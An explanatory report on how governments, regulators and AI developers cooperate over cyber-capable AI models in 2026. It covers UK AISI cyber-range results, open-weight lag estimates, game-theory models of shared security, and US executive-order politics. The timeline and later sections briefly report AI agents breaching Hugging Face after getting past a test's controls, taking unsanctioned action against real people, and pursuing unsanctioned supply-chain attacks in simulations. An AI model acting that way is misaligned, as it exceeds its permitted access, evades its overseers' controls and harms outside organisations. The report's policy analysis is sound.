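# Cooperation between governments, regulators and AI firms on cyber-capable AI

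## What is cyber-capable AI, and who holds which part of the problem?

A cyber-capable AI is a model that can find software flaws, build working attacks or run parts of a network intrusion with little human help. The leading examples in 2026 are general-purpose language models, the same products people use to write code and summarise documents. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute thinks these models increasingly gain attack skill as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. A developer therefore cannot avoid the problem just by not training a model for hacking.

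The firms that build these models can restrict them but cannot repair the software the models attack. Other firms write that software, and others run it. Public bodies have intelligence and legal powers that no firm has. Public-private cooperation is a standing arrangement in which public bodies and firms share information, access, work or decisions for a public aim.

### From flaw to intrusion

An attack usually begins with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone can abuse. Suppose a web server copies each visitor's request into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the request's length. An overlong request crashes the server. An attacker who studies the crash may find a request that makes the server run the attacker's commands instead. Once that request works reliably, it is an exploit.

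Turning a software flaw into a working exploit can be harder than finding the flaw. In 2026, NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* distinguished between these two abilities. Several leading models could spot vulnerabilities, but Anthropic, a US developer, claimed that its Claude Mythos Preview could also turn them into working exploits by itself. The claim covered "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

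An exploit typically gives the attacker a foothold on one machine. In the intrusion that follows, the attacker maps the network, steals passwords, moves to other machines and gains administrator rights, then copies data or shuts systems down. Defenders can interrupt any of these steps if they notice in time.

A patch removes a flaw and disables the exploits that depend on it. It protects only the machines on which somebody installs it, and it does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look for the flaw. For these reasons, people who find flaws customarily follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and allowing time for a patch before making the flaw public.

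### What the models can do

The most detailed public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Some of its tests are "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a single system to retrieve hidden text. Its cyber ranges are harder tests, in which a model must chain many steps together across a simulated network.

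One cyber range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover of a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the range. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

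In May UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts; the earlier version had never finished it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 came close to finishing The Last Ones in a typical run.

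The Last Ones was an easy target, though, because it had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, and began building a harder target.

That successor, "Zero Energy", took five months to build. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on defending networks, reviewed the design. It simulates a company doing sensitive research. The network has three separate systems of Windows accounts, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that blocks malicious programs. UK AISI did not plant a way to break in. It gave the models no login credentials and one objective, which was to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password.

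| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs. The "five hours" in the headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Engadget noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

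UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems a fair description of the models' skill, since bigger budgets, better tools or a human partner could all improve the results. But it would mislead as a guide to their odds against a real company, because the models ran without the safeguards of the public versions and no human or AI team was watching the network. The network's builders had also switched off one of Windows' own protections for technical reasons, and a router error let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they started further in than UK AISI intended.

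However, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be better secured than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks unaided, but he saw no evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

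Evidence from real software also shows improvement. Irregular, a firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, still well under half, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

UK AISI also estimates how fast models' cyber capability is improving. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The revision raised the implied annual growth from just under threefold to nearly sixfold.

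The February figure is fairly robust, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Later results are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, but only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The test had run out of difficult tasks, and UK AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

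### One skill, two uses and a short head start

Defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it, which means doing the same search as an attacker. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* suggests that defenders use AI to check their own code before deploying it. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using frontier models to look for configuration errors on the institute's own cloud platform. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes Chichester, an NCSC official, as saying that the British government was using the models to find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to uncover.

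Because of this overlap, a model that refuses attackers will also refuse many defenders. A request to find a memory error and show that it is exploitable reads much the same from either group. By August 2026, defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders. This is a form of restricted release, in which a developer gives a model first, or only, to vetted users. Anthropic had done something similar in April with Mythos Preview, through its Project Glasswing.

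Restricted release delays wider access to a capability only while nobody else offers it freely. The important comparison is with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run. The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban accounts and withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't reliably do any of this, and users can remove the refusals trained into the model.

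In July UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on cyber ranges. The open models were also cheaper to run, which adds to the concern. A full-length range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

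That lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to look for flaws before the same ability circulates without safeguards. If the July estimate held for Mythos Preview, open models would have reached its April level between August and November 2026. But UK AISI warned that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the spring's jump, so they may not have reached that level. In a preliminary assessment with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier AI, AISI found that the open-weight Kimi K3 still trailed the leading US closed models. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

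The usable head start is shorter than the lag, because defenders have to obtain access, find the flaws, write the patches and get them installed within the same few months. An operator that takes five months to install an update may have no advantage left.

### Who holds what

Each of these tasks falls to somebody different. The table gives the usual position; details vary by country and sector.

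| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | What their newest models can do, and how customers use them | Release dates, access rules, safeguards, account bans | The power to patch other firms' software; sight of rivals' models and of classified threats |
| Software makers and volunteer maintainers | Their code, and what a hasty repair might break | The patch | Power to make users install it; for volunteers, paid time and often access to the best models |
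| Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power, water, banks and hospitals | Their own networks, and which systems cannot stop | Installing patches, isolating machines, restoring service | The source code of products they buy; early warning of new model capabilities; replacements for old systems |
| Security agencies | Hostile states' and criminals' methods, partly from secret sources | Warnings, technical advice, help during incidents | Direct control of private networks and, usually, of the models |
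| Sector regulators | Weaknesses common to a whole industry | Licences, inspections, penalties | AI specialists; authority over AI developers and many software suppliers |
| Elected governments | Competing public priorities, and how much risk voters will accept | Laws, budgets, diplomacy, the mandates of agencies | Technical detail; speed; reach over models built abroad |

Zero Energy shows that establishing a single useful fact can require many of these parties. OpenAI's models had to be available with their safeguards off. SpecterOps knew how attackers move through company networks, the NCSC could judge whether the defences were realistic, and UK AISI ran the test. The result still covers only one developer. UK AISI says it expects to test other firms' models, but until it does, outsiders cannot compare different firms' models on this range.

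Developers' own claims are a weak substitute for independent testing, because a firm that warns its model is dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, recounts that governments wanted independent verification when experts disagreed about Mythos Preview, and that UK AISI could provide it because it had run the same tests on earlier models. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through a classified benchmarking process.

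The table makes each party look more unified than it is. Much of what a group knows stays in separate silos, of which three matter most:

- Agencies work apart from one another. Each has its own mandate and secrecy rules, and an intelligence service may know of a flaw that it is not free to describe to the regulator of water companies.
- Industries work apart from one another. Firms often exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body for one sector. A bank and a hospital may run the same vulnerable software and belong to different ISACs.
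- Rival firms work apart from one another. If one AI developer bans an attacker, the attacker can open an account with a competitor, which learns nothing from the first case unless the two firms talk. Talking means admitting that a safeguard failed.

### Main events, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview; UK AISI later reports the first complete run of The Last Ones.
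- April: The UK government writes to business leaders about AI cyber threats, in a letter covered by WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.
- May: UK AISI publishes its estimate that cyber time horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months.
- 11–13 July: Attackers breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; OpenAI later finds that its own agents were the likely culprits.
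- July: UK AISI puts the open-weight lag at 4 to 7 months.
- 10 August: OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders, days after delaying GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability.
- August: UK AISI discloses that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.
- September: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says meets its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.
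- 28 September: UK AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.
- 23 October: UK AISI publishes its analysis of why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in the incident at the institute.
- Mid-November: OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards, a date given by the Hungarian outlet Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026).
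- Late November: An AI-assisted attack disables online services of the UK Department for Work and Pensions; the government does not immediately name an attacker.
- 30 November: UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls the moment a "tipping point" and promises to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.
- 1 December: UK AISI publishes the Zero Energy results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the NCSC tells organisations to review any cyber-risk analysis dating from 2025 or earlier.
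- 4 December: Date set for King Charles III's AI safety summit at Buckingham Palace.

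## Can any government, regulator or firm manage the risk alone?

Any organisation can lower its own risk without waiting for others. Toby Murray, in *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, advises organisations to start by knowing which systems they own, which of those attackers can reach, and how to test and install patches quickly. Firms can also use AI to defend their own networks. OpenAI uses it to sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them and to search the company's systems for routes an attacker could take, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said one of the company's products found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour dealing with them.

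A small state has options too. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), a group of Estonian officials, bankers, academics and consultants, wrote *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a defence plan for countries that face more attacks than they can handle. They advise a government to decide in advance which services must not fail, and to raise security through enforceable standards. They accept that some attacks will succeed and aim to prevent any from being decisive.

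Brockman nevertheless concluded that "no company can do this alone". The case for collective action rests on the limits of these separate efforts. Each organisation needs knowledge that others hold, and harm reaches it through networks that others run. Many organisations also repeat the same work, while some defenders cannot afford to do it at all.

### Knowledge in different hands

Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft detected destructive malware aimed at Ukrainian networks. It warned Kyiv and sent out new protections through its Defender security service, while Ukraine moved critical government data into commercial clouds abroad. Roberto Baldoni, the founding head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, recounts the episode in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The response needed both parties, because Ukraine's government could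 not update Defender itself and Microsoft had no authority to move state records abroad.

Baldoni expects AI agents to strengthen this dependence, because the company that hosts a misbehaving agent may be the only party able to suspend it immediately. A government could try to build the same capability itself, but he thinks it would waste money copying infrastructure that firms already run.

Dean Ball's essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (May 2026) adds two doubts about government acting alone. The first is about capacity. CAISI, the US testing centre, had a budget of less than $10 million and no formal authorisation from Congress, though legislators could fix both. The second is about motive, which more money would not change. Governments are the only legitimate actors with a reason to find software flaws and keep them secret, because their spies and military hackers use them. The United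 States has an interagency process for deciding which flaws to disclose, and it has sometimes withheld flaws in American products from the companies that make them. Ball therefore fears that an agency with sole control over flaw-finding models would hoard the flaws they find.

That is a good reason not to give an intelligence service sole control. It is a weaker reason to deny sole control to a civilian agency with published duties, and firms have conflicts of interest too.

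### Harm that arrives through somebody else's network

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they first had to get past the controls on a test that OpenAI was running. Hugging Face could strengthen its own defences but had no say over those controls. *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* (Komaitis, 2026) gives an older example, in which attackers assembled networks of poorly secured devices in one country and used them to disrupt hospitals and pipelines in others.

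This kind of exposure also weakens a firm's reasons to protect itself. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) explains why, starting with the example of airline baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags still carries bags transferred from airlines that do not. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled in a bag from Malta that nobody inspected at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

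In a simple example, two identical firms have connected networks. Each either pays c for protection or goes without. A breach costs L = 100. An unprotected firm has a probability p = 0.2 of a direct breach, and protection cuts this to zero. Separately, an unprotected firm has a probability q = 0.3 of letting through an attack that harms its partner. The partner's own protection does not stop that attack, because it comes over a trusted connection. A firm can suffer the loss only once.

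If its partner protects itself, a firm can only be breached directly, so protection is worth pL = 20. If the partner does not, protection is worth only p(1 − q)L = 14, because stopping a direct breach saves nothing when the firm would also be breached through its partner.

Suppose protection costs 17. The table gives the expected cost to one firm.

| | Partner protects | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
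| Firm protects | 17 | 17 + 30 = 47 |
| Firm does not | 20 | 20 + 24 = 44 |

The 24 in the last cell is (1 − p)qL, the expected harm from the partner in cases where a direct breach has not already caused the damage.

A firm that expects its partner to protect will also protect, because that costs it 17 rather than 20. If it expects its partner not to protect, it will not protect either, because that costs it 44 rather than 47. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, but the first costs each firm 17 and the second 44. To reach the lower-cost outcome, the firms need only a reason to trust each other, which an industry association might supply. Nobody has to police the agreement once both have protected, because neither firm gains by breaking it.

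Trust is not enough if protection costs 25. If its partner is protected, a firm pays 25 to protect itself and expects to lose only 20 if it doesn't. If its partner is unprotected, the firm's expected total cost is 55 with protection and 44 without. Both firms therefore go without protection and expect to lose 44 each, although both would be better off if each paid 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a firm that promised to protect itself would do better by breaking the promise.

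In this case, a subsidy or a rule has to change the firms' payoffs. A subsidy of more than 11, or a fine of the same size for not protecting, would make protection the better choice for each firm whatever its partner did. A subsidy between 5 and 11 would bring back the earlier problem, where each firm protects if it trusts the other to. Public money and voluntary coordination can therefore substitute for each other to some extent.

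With the same numbers, a regulator with authority over only one of the firms could get both to protect themselves if protection costs 17. Once the regulator orders that firm to protect itself, its partner finds protection worthwhile too. If protection costs 25, the partner stays unprotected and its expected loss drops from 44 to 20, while the regulated firm's total cost rises from 44 to 55. The two firms' combined cost still falls, but a banking supervisor could expect banks to complain about suppliers the supervisor does not regulate.

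Larger networks make the problem worse. If an unprotected firm can infect all the others, as Kunreuther and Heal assume for computer viruses, each unprotected neighbour makes protection worth less to a firm. With the figures above, protection is worth 14 to a firm with one unprotected neighbour, about 5 with four and less than 1 with ten.

However, a campaign need not win over every firm separately. A later paper by Heal and Kunreuther, *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, gives conditions under which a group of firms can tip all the rest into protecting themselves. The smallest group able to do this is the cheapest. That would favour starting with the few firms that most affect everyone else's risk, perhaps large cloud and software companies.

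Kunreuther and Heal had to simplify a good deal to get these results. Their firms are risk-neutral, know the probabilities, decide once and buy either complete protection against direct breaches or none. Real firms can also reduce indirect harm. A bank, for example, can divide its network so that an infection from a supplier stops at a boundary, or refuse to connect to suppliers that fail a security check. The model also holds p and q fixed, whereas an attacker who meets a protected firm may move on to a weaker one. The figures here are illustrative. They help match a remedy to a type of problem, but no government could use them to set a subsidy for a water company.

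### Repeated work, and why firms share too little

Thousands of organisations run the same software. If each searches it separately for flaws, most of them will repeat work that others have already done. Some repetition is useful, since two searches may find different flaws, but there is little need for several defenders to write the same warning.

A software maker can prevent much of this waste by itself by checking its code before release, which protects every customer at once. Open-source projects often have no owner with the staff to do this, so OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits set up a joint scheme called Patch the Planet. More than 30 projects, including Python and the file-transfer tool cURL, had agreed to take part, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*.

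Firms may refuse to share security information even when they would all gain from sharing it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security and how much of the results to share. In the simplest version, work shared by the partner is as useful to a firm as its own.

Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on security if they worked alone. If each shares half of what it produces with the other, each needs to spend only about 6.7 to be as secure as before, because the other 3.3 comes from its partner.

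If one firm stops sharing, its partner receives nothing and goes back to spending 10. Half of that still reaches the firm that stopped, which can cut its own spending to 5. The partner can see the same advantage in stopping, and once it does, both are back to spending 10. Gordon and colleagues found that when firms choose for themselves how much to share, the only equilibrium is no sharing.

A government that forced the firms to share would lower their costs but might not improve security, because each firm may respond by spending less of its own money on it. In the simplest version, the firms take the entire gain as savings. In other examples security improves, and in one the chance of a breach rises by about 4%. The firms may therefore be content with a sharing agreement that saves them money, even if it doesn't bring the reduction in breaches that the government wanted.

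Competition gives firms further reasons to stay silent, though Gordon and colleagues left it out of their equations. A firm may win customers when a rival suffers a breach, and may lose customers if its own breach becomes known. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. The survey is old, and is better evidence of why early sharing bodies struggled than of current practice.

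Fisher (2003) reported on a more hopeful rival model from two Harvard researchers, one of them Stuart Schechter, who found that firms that share attack data become less attractive targets. If they are right, sharing directly benefits the sharer, an effect that Gordon and colleagues left out. Even so, the Harvard researchers expected many of the benefits to take time.

Gordon and colleagues suggest rewarding disclosure with subsidies tied to how much a member shares, or with government-subsidised insurance. They also work out a more exact scheme, in which the sharing body charges each member for the losses the other members suffer and returns a fixed sum to each. This gives each firm a reason to care about everyone's losses. But the body would need to verify those losses and know how each firm's spending affects its risk, which would be difficult for a membership organisation.

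### Defenders who cannot pay

The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* points out that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are among the institutions least able to defend themselves. They may have few security staff and run machines too old to update. Their own financial losses are also only part of the damage. If an attack closes an emergency department for a week, patients bear much of the harm. Kunreuther and Heal make the same point about buildings. A collapse harms people other than the owner, which they treat as a reason for building codes.

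This is the problem a single government is best placed to solve, because it can tax and spend without anyone else's agreement. Developers can help too. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits for *Daybreak*, its set of cyber-defence products. Credits are useful to a hospital that already has people to act on the results, but they do not pay for a night shift or replace equipment that no longer receives patches.

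### Who called for collective action in 2026

On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that models capable of serious cyber attacks were months from wide availability. On 27 August OpenAI published an industry open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, signed by more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) stressed that organisations had only months to prepare.

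The signatories had requests for almost everyone:

- Every organisation should treat cyber defence with the urgency of a live incident, fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and put other controls around systems it cannot patch.
- Security companies should test defences continuously against the strongest models, help infrastructure operators install tools, and judge progress by how many organisations they protect and how fast they contain attacks.
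- Governments should share threat intelligence, pay for defence at essential services that lack money or staff, widen access to defensive AI and impose costs on attackers.
- AI developers should provide access, "significant funding", training and hands-on help, make AI agents traceable, and share credible threat assessments with governments and open-source maintainers.

The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reported that the letter names no amount of money. The letter also sets no deadlines. Its signatories gave governments a lot of advice on funding and access but did not ask them to regulate AI developers.

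Many of the letter's signatories stand to profit if readers take its advice. Accenture, Check Point, Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM all signed, and ITPro lists the same five as partners in OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Some security firms build OpenAI's models into what they sell. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced an expansion of the partner programme 17 days before the letter appeared. The signatories also include banks and insurers, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) noted. Their interest is different because they lose money when attacks succeed. OpenAI's published list of signatories includes no hospital or water company, although the letter gives both as examples of what is at risk.

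A commercial motive does not make the warning false. The Five Eyes agencies and the US National Academies sell no security products, and they support the warning more firmly than the advice to buy such products. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* reports that an expert consultation by the Academies also called for better software, faster response and more sharing of threat intelligence. Murray, commenting on the Five Eyes statement, warned that buying AI before fixing the basics would be a mistake.

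In its 21 October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls the defenders' head start a "defender's window". Unlike the August signatories, OpenAI here asks governments for binding requirements that would oblige developers of frontier models, services that host the models, businesses that build on them and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants stronger public institutions, and it cites its own agents' attack on Hugging Face as evidence that the whole industry needs higher standards. OpenAI would have to comply with such rules itself, although a firm of its size could absorb the cost more easily than a small competitor.

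Ball proposes a public-private consortium that would pass information about flaws to infrastructure operators, with the government sorting those operators into tiers. He would expand Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-release programme, into this consortium by adding other AI developers and more owners of physical infrastructure. He also wants privately run, publicly licensed bodies to verify developers' safety claims, and discloses that he is an affiliate of Fathom, a non-profit that has worked on legislation for such bodies. He calls his answer on the consortium "very cursory" and does not say what obligations members would have to one another. That omission matters if Gordon and colleagues are right about free-riding, because a member could collect everyone else's findings without contributing any.

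Baldoni focuses more on who may act in an emergency. His CEPA essay proposes that governments define in advance when companies may take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as revoking access or suspending an agent. Anything beyond that, particularly entering another country's networks, would need a public decision. He adds that governments need enough expertise to judge what companies tell them, or their authority will exist "only on paper".

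### Could markets, courts or legislation do the job instead?

Software makers already have good reason to find and fix flaws in their own products, as Ball accepts, and AI may strengthen the case for leaving security to the market. In the two-firm model, if better tools cut the cost of protection from 17 to 13, each firm protects itself whether or not its partner does. A greater threat can have the same effect: if p rises from 0.2 to 0.3, protection is worth 21 even to a firm with an unprotected partner, so both firms would buy it even at 17.

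But AI may also help attackers move from one network to the next. If q doubles to 0.6 at the same time, the 21 falls to 12, and the firms again need each other's assurance. Nobody can tell from theory which effect will be larger. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the National Academies consultation, says the early internet showed that, without the right incentives, security gets less attention than new capabilities.

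Insurance could supply some of those incentives. An insurer covering only one of the two firms would cut that firm's premium by 14 if it invested in protection, which is less than the 17 that protection costs. A single insurer covering both firms could require both to invest and could cut each premium by 20. But few connected firms share an insurer, and insurance can make a firm careless unless the insurer inspects it.

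Liability looks stronger in theory. If a firm had to pay for the harm it passed on and its partner was protected, it would spend up to (p + q)L on protection, or 50 in the example. It would therefore buy protection at a price of 25 without a subsidy or a committee. But courts would have to establish whose weakness let the attacker through. Kunreuther and Heal point out that investigators needed many months of expert forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bag, and they think the expense of such disputes favours leaving each party with its own losses unless there is clear negligence. Ball doubts that liability deals well with rare catastrophes, partly because a bankrupt company cannot compensate a country.

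The argument for binding law is harder to answer, because a statute also covers firms that don't care enough to join a voluntary body. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, goodwill alone is not enough when protection costs a firm more than it gains, even if its neighbours are protected. Raieste and colleagues therefore choose enforceable standards for Estonia, and OpenAI concedes the principle of such standards in its blueprint. A shared minimum standard does not require a consortium, though whether such rules work without penalties is a separate question.

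A country can bind operators on its territory by law and still be attacked from abroad with models that others released. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in April that criminals do not need the most advanced models to do real harm, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), so national rules on frontier models would address only part of the threat. Komaitis adds that governments may use a real danger to justify cutting their networks off from one another, which would make countries without good defensive AI easier to attack and to use as launch points for attacks on others.

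One weakness of cooperation is delay. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a consortium that spent half a year agreeing on its membership could lose most of the head start it was meant to use. Baldoni suggests settling permissions in advance, which would avoid negotiating in the middle of an attack, but the parties would still have to negotiate them first. The precedent for global agreement is poor, as Komaitis notes that the United Nations working group on digital security repeatedly failed to agree on substantive final reports. Arrangements among a few willing countries and firms are likely to come sooner but leave out some of the weakest networks.

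## What do political leaders add to technical expertise?

UK AISI can measure whether a model is able to take over a simulated company network, but these measurements can't show how long a developer should wait before selling that model, or whether taxpayers should pay to replace old hospital computers that it could attack. Such choices set one group's interests against another's. Experts can estimate the consequences of each option, but they lack the authority to decide who should bear the burden. Elected leaders have that authority, and their office also gives them several practical powers.

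| Power | What firms can do for themselves | What takes public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Convening rivals | Hold meetings, publish joint letters | Bringing in agencies with secret intelligence; exempting the talks from competition law |
| Ordering agencies to act | Ask | Setting tasks and deadlines across departments |
| Spending | Pay for programmes they choose, for as long as they choose | Taxing, and paying for defence that earns nobody a profit |
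| Changing the law | Lobby, write voluntary standards | Binding firms that refuse to join |
| Negotiating with other states | Advise, lend specialists | Committing a country |
| Making a choice legitimate | Consult and explain | Answering to the voters who bear the risk |

Firms can therefore supply some of the convening and money, but not the other four. Of those four, legitimacy is easy to underrate. A developer answers to its customers and shareholders. A patient whose hospital closes after a cyberattack may be neither, but she may well be a voter, and political leaders answer to voters.

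No single leader holds every power in the right-hand column. A US president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress can pass laws and approve new funding. The American cases of 2026 rest almost entirely on presidential orders and invitations, so they are better evidence about convening and commanding than about legislation.

### The drafting of Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April sped up work on AI policy that the White House had already begun. According to Insurance Journal, Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, led the effort and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that month. Officials wanted more federal agencies to use Mythos to search their networks for flaws. They also discussed requiring government approval for new AI systems.

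The draft order that reached Trump in May would have set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm that compared the draft with the final text. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took his objections to the president in person. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, saying that he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and that it might weaken the United States against China.

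He signed a revised version in private on 2 June, which cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30. BGR found only one other notable change, which formally added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

Accounts differ on who won. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying a release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, influenced the order, which rules out compulsory licensing. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thinks Sacks "lost the war". The government would still set the standard for which models count, and firms still feared that the voluntary system would later become compulsory. BGR's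 comparison does not list the ban on licensing among the changes, which suggests that officials had dropped compulsory approval before 21 May.

Political leaders contributed most clearly by instructing agencies. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up the classified benchmarking process. Technical staff at one agency could have designed such a process, but they could not have required the others to join or given the NSA's director the final decision. The order did much less about funding. It told the budget office to find out within 30 days whether any existing grant programmes had spare funds for AI flaw detection.

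The choice of 30 days is weaker evidence for the value of political judgement. The reported arguments for it concerned release schedules and China, not how long testers need. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked what the government meant to do with a model it received 30 days early. Unlike a vulnerability report, early access to a model does not show a software maker what to fix until someone uses the model to search for flaws.

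But the shorter period might have helped private defenders. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, and ninety days of government-only access could have used up between two-fifths and three-quarters of that time before private defenders received the model. This assumes that open developers would have kept to the same schedule. If they learn partly by studying closed models after release, a later release might have slowed them too.

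Critics of political leadership can point to two problems in this episode. Trump reversed himself within hours of the ceremony, so any agency or firm that had prepared for a 90-day review had to start again. Rivalry with China also changed the aim, so officials who had set out to protect networks ended up arguing about how small a delay a review could impose on American firms.

The best reply to the first complaint is that a voluntary scheme is useless unless developers join it, and a 12-day delay turned the scheme's best-connected critic into a supporter. The China argument also has some force, because holding back an American model protects nobody for long if a foreign competitor releases an equally capable one. But that is a reason to keep reviews short rather than to do without them.

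Leaders can also damage cooperation that already works. In March the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to remove Anthropic from military work in a dispute over the safeguards the company wanted in government contracts. The NSA kept working with Anthropic anyway. In his order three months later, Trump told Hegseth's department to collaborate more with the private sector on defending its systems.

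### A warning from five countries' experts

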